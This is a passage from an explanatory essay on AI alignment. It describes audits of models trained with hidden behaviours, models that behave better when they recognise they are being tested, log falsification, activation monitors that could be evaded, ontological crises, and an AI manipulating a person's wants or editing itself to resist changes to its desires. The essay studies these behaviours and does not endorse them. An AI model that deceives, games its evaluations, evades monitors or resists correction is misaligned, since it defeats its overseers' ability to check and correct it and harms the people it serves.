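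Four teams and one model are a small sample, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These include secretly trying to make users emotionally attached to the model and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some versions learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from conversations in which an assistant displayed it. Further training then made all the versions less likely to admit to it.

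The auditor, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful added tool had another model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside its role as an assistant. With that tool, the auditor succeeded 58.0% of the time.

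Tools that read or changed the network's activations helped less. A sparse autoencoder raised detection of one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation from one run in 16 to eight in 16, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models reported faults they didn't have and the auditor pursued these false leads. The auditor also failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheats on programming tests, it found features related to competitive programming but kept asking general questions about puzzles.

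The auditor's success depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% with the hardest, which had learned from conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. Nobody knows which group a future system would resemble. Every model tested had a behaviour to find, so these rates don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly accuse a harmless one. Narrow fine-tuning may also leave clearer traces than an aim that forms gradually during ordinary training, as the robot's preference for tidiness did. An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the father's wishes govern the robot's plans.

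### Tests that the system recognises

Paired scenarios and audits both rely on a system behaving the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared early and late versions of a model from one training run that included no safety training. The share of samples in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one.

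Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, later explained that the run was part of o3's training. The increase occurred on alignment tests, although the run had not trained the model on such tests. On ability tests, the model never mentioned being in an alignment test. But metagaming, their broader term for any reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model, increased on both kinds of test. The term applies whether or not the model thinks it is in a test.

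A simple calculation shows what this does to a behavioural test. Suppose the robot follows the father's wishes 90% of the time when it recognises a test and 50% of the time otherwise. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, its measured score is

$$0.9q + 0.5(1 - q)$$

It scores about 51% when *q* is 2% and about 58% when *q* is 20.6%. The designers see a seven-point improvement, even though the father is treated no better. Comparing the two versions of a paired scenario doesn't remove the error, because both look equally like a test.

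Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research changed o3's reasoning and found that thoughts about being evaluated made it less likely to act covertly, for example by lying or secretly breaking rules. In a separate experiment, training o3 to apply written rules against deception cut its covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but the share of samples in which it mentioned evaluation rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests. But models sometimes guessed the purpose of a test and misbehaved anyway, and in many of the settings that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined, misbehaviour stayed about as common while metagaming increased.

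The percentages also cover only what the models wrote down. In a test that tempts a model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in that run to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model was behaving well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its other reasons. Activations can sometimes reveal unwritten reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. However, if the designers train the robot until the monitor no longer flags anything, the robot may only learn to evade the monitor.

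### When the system's concepts change

Further training can weaken a link that has passed every test. Apollo Research's rules cut covert actions by o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 8.7% to 0.3%. After additional training on skills such as coding, the rate rose to 0.8%, and the model treated the rules slightly more as suggestions.

New knowledge can cause a deeper problem, even if nobody changes the goal. The usual example is a system that has to make as much diamond as possible. Its first world model describes matter as atoms of various elements, and its value function counts the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Then the system learns nuclear physics and replaces that model with one that contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no item labelled "carbon atom". If the value function still relies on that label, it scores every plan zero, and the planner has no basis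 for choosing among them.

The designers could translate the goal by counting nuclei with six protons. Most of these nuclei have six neutrons, but about one in a hundred has seven. The old model didn't represent this difference, so the old goal doesn't settle whether both kinds count. A system that counted only those with six neutrons might waste effort removing the others from its diamonds.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early paper on the problem, describes a system that has to keep a room at a certain temperature. The system defines temperature by the movement of atoms, then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. After this shift in ontology, it can't plan until it has reinterpreted its goal. De Blanc rejects defining the goal only by what the sensors report, even though the sensors stay the same when the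 system's model changes, because people care about the world outside the sensors and a system with such a goal might tamper with its sensors.

He proposes a map *φ* from the new model to the old one. For each new state *s*, it gives the probability that *s* corresponds to each old state *s₀*, so the old utility function *U* can score the new states:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s_0} \varphi(s_0 \mid s)\, U(s_0)$$

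A program searches for two maps, one in each direction between the old and new models, that best allow each model to reproduce the other's predictions. It uses only how the states behave, not their names. In de Blanc's example, a system wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes is four squares long, then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The new right-hand end therefore got a utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as most people would expect.

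De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. It also works best when the two models have nearly the same structure, which is when the crisis is mildest. Later researchers hoped instead for a world model with several levels, in which the concept "diamond" remains while the physics beneath it changes. People seem to do something like this, as when a jeweller learns about neutrons and goes on buying the same stones.

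New physics is a minor threat to the concepts the father's wishes rely on, such as a handrail. Handrails still exist in a quantum world, and if Wentworth is right about natural abstractions, a system will keep such concepts because they remain useful for prediction. But Byrnes points out that a system has to judge new technologies by the world they would create, and that world's natural abstractions may differ from today's.

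Two robots could have concepts of "human flourishing" that agree in ordinary life but disagree in new situations. People who feel content also tend to have real friends and run their own lives. Suppose one robot's concept gives contentment, real friendship and independence weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other's gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. A handrail that raises each of the three by 0.6 scores 0.6 under both concepts. As long as the three rise and fall together, no test will distinguish the robots. Then someone invents a headset that gives the father delightful imaginary company all day. It raises contentment by 1 and the other two by 0, so the first robot rates it 0.8 and prefers it to the handrail, while the second rates it 0.2.

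Nothing in the earlier examples determines which robot is right. A person who had never thought about such headsets would consult his own reactions, and Byrnes thinks this makes the concept seem more stable than it is. To most people "flourishing" partly means "good", so they use their whole moral sense to judge whether some strange future counts as flourishing. A system that has learned only which things are associated with the word can't do that.

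Some of Byrnes's readers think he underrates current language models, which often give sensible answers about unfamiliar moral cases. He replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those cases are more familiar than they look. The readers have a point about headsets, since plenty of stories already feature them. The dispute is over situations that no one has imagined, which makes it hard to test.

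### Living people and a stored copy of their wants

The designers can reduce their reliance on an old concept by having the robot refer to the father himself. His judgement can then extend to headsets when they arrive. Alternatively, they can store a detailed record of what he wants today. If *θ(s′)* describes what he will want in outcome *s′*, *θ₀* is the stored copy and *U* measures how well an outcome satisfies a set of wants, the two scores for a plan are

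$$\text{living person: } \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U(s'; \theta(s')) \qquad\qquad \text{stored copy: } \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U(s'; \theta_0)$$

Suppose the father wants to keep sleeping upstairs, and a handrail would satisfy that wish at 6. After a bad stumble, he changes his mind and asks for a bed on the ground floor. The robot that refers to the living man moves the bed, but the robot with the stored copy installs the handrail because its record still lists his wish to sleep upstairs.

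But the first robot has an incentive to change what the father wants. If it could persuade him to want nothing except a tidy sofa, tidying the sofa would score 9 by his new wants and beat the handrail. By the stored copy of his wants, the same plan scores 0, because he still can't get upstairs safely. Steiner's "human values as of 2020" is also a stored copy, and he chose a fixed date because of this incentive.

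A stored copy of the father's opinions also has gaps. If it contains nothing about headsets, the robot has to work out what he would have thought, and it can't check the answer with him without giving up the protection the copy provides. The problem is worse if the robot's concepts have changed since it made the record, because it may then mistranslate "what he would accept", and the record can't correct that mistake as the father's reactions could if he were present.

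As a compromise, the robot could score every plan by what the father wants when it chooses, and update the scoring as his wants change. It would then move the bed after the stumble. Like the planner that used its present score, it would gain nothing from persuading him to want something else, but it would have some reason to prevent him from changing his mind. The designers might weaken that reason by having the robot also serve his wish to make up his own mind, if he has such a wish and the robot represents it well.

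### Correcting desires too much or too little

The choice between living people and a record is part of a wider question about how long designers should keep correcting a system's desires. Byrnes described the dangers on both sides in 2025. The brain-like AI he considers learns in two ways. One process updates its world model, as when a person hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates its desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. Designers can't stop the first process without making the system useless, but they could slow or stop the second.

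If the designers never stop the reward from updating the system's desires, the desires come to fit the reward more and more closely, including its mistakes. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. His example is a system that gets good feedback by kidnapping the families of the people who give the feedback.

Byrnes thinks stopping the process after a fixed time is too crude. It would work if the system learned the desire its designers intended before it learned the flaws in the reward, which is close to what Wentworth hoped noisy ratings would achieve. But Byrnes doubts this order, and expects a system to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed as a direct result of catching the system. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong desire.

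Correcting too little, or under-sculpting, has its own dangers. The result depends on accidents, such as which desires the system formed first, though Byrnes considers this fairly minor. His main worry, which he also had about editing valences, is that the concepts behind the desires shift as the system learns, and nothing pulls them back towards what people meant. He gives the example of a helpful AI that could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Doing so fits some parts of the idea of helpfulness and clashes with others, and a system whose desires are no longer corrected might decide almost at random.

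The system, rather than its designers, may also decide whether its desires change. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to develop a desire to smoke. An AI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires, or edit its own code to prevent such changes. Whether this helped or did harm would depend on whether its desires were good.

Byrnes looks to human compassion for a way to avoid both dangers. On his account, the brain learns to respond to other people's feelings when it detects a face or a voice. This learning pauses when nobody is there, but the learned response continues to work. That is part of why most people don't gradually learn to cheat absent friends, even when they would benefit from it. A robot that worked similarly would revise its model of the father's comfort while it could see and hear him, but not when its only evidence was a number from the daughter's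 app.

This would require a reward that depends on what the system is thinking as well as on what it does, and Byrnes doesn't claim to have designed one. He also considers giving the system a desire precise enough to survive any change in its concepts, but he knows of none that is also safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly and useful against other, dangerous AIs. Researchers disagree about how badly an under-corrected system would go wrong. Some expect it to drift or make philosophical mistakes, while Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failure, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

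Designers who pause the corrections need to know when to resume them. They can rerun the paired scenarios each time the robot learns something substantial, as long as some of the pairs involve what it has learned. If the robot has just found out about stairlifts, they will need to ask the father what he thinks of them, because his earlier answers don't cover them.
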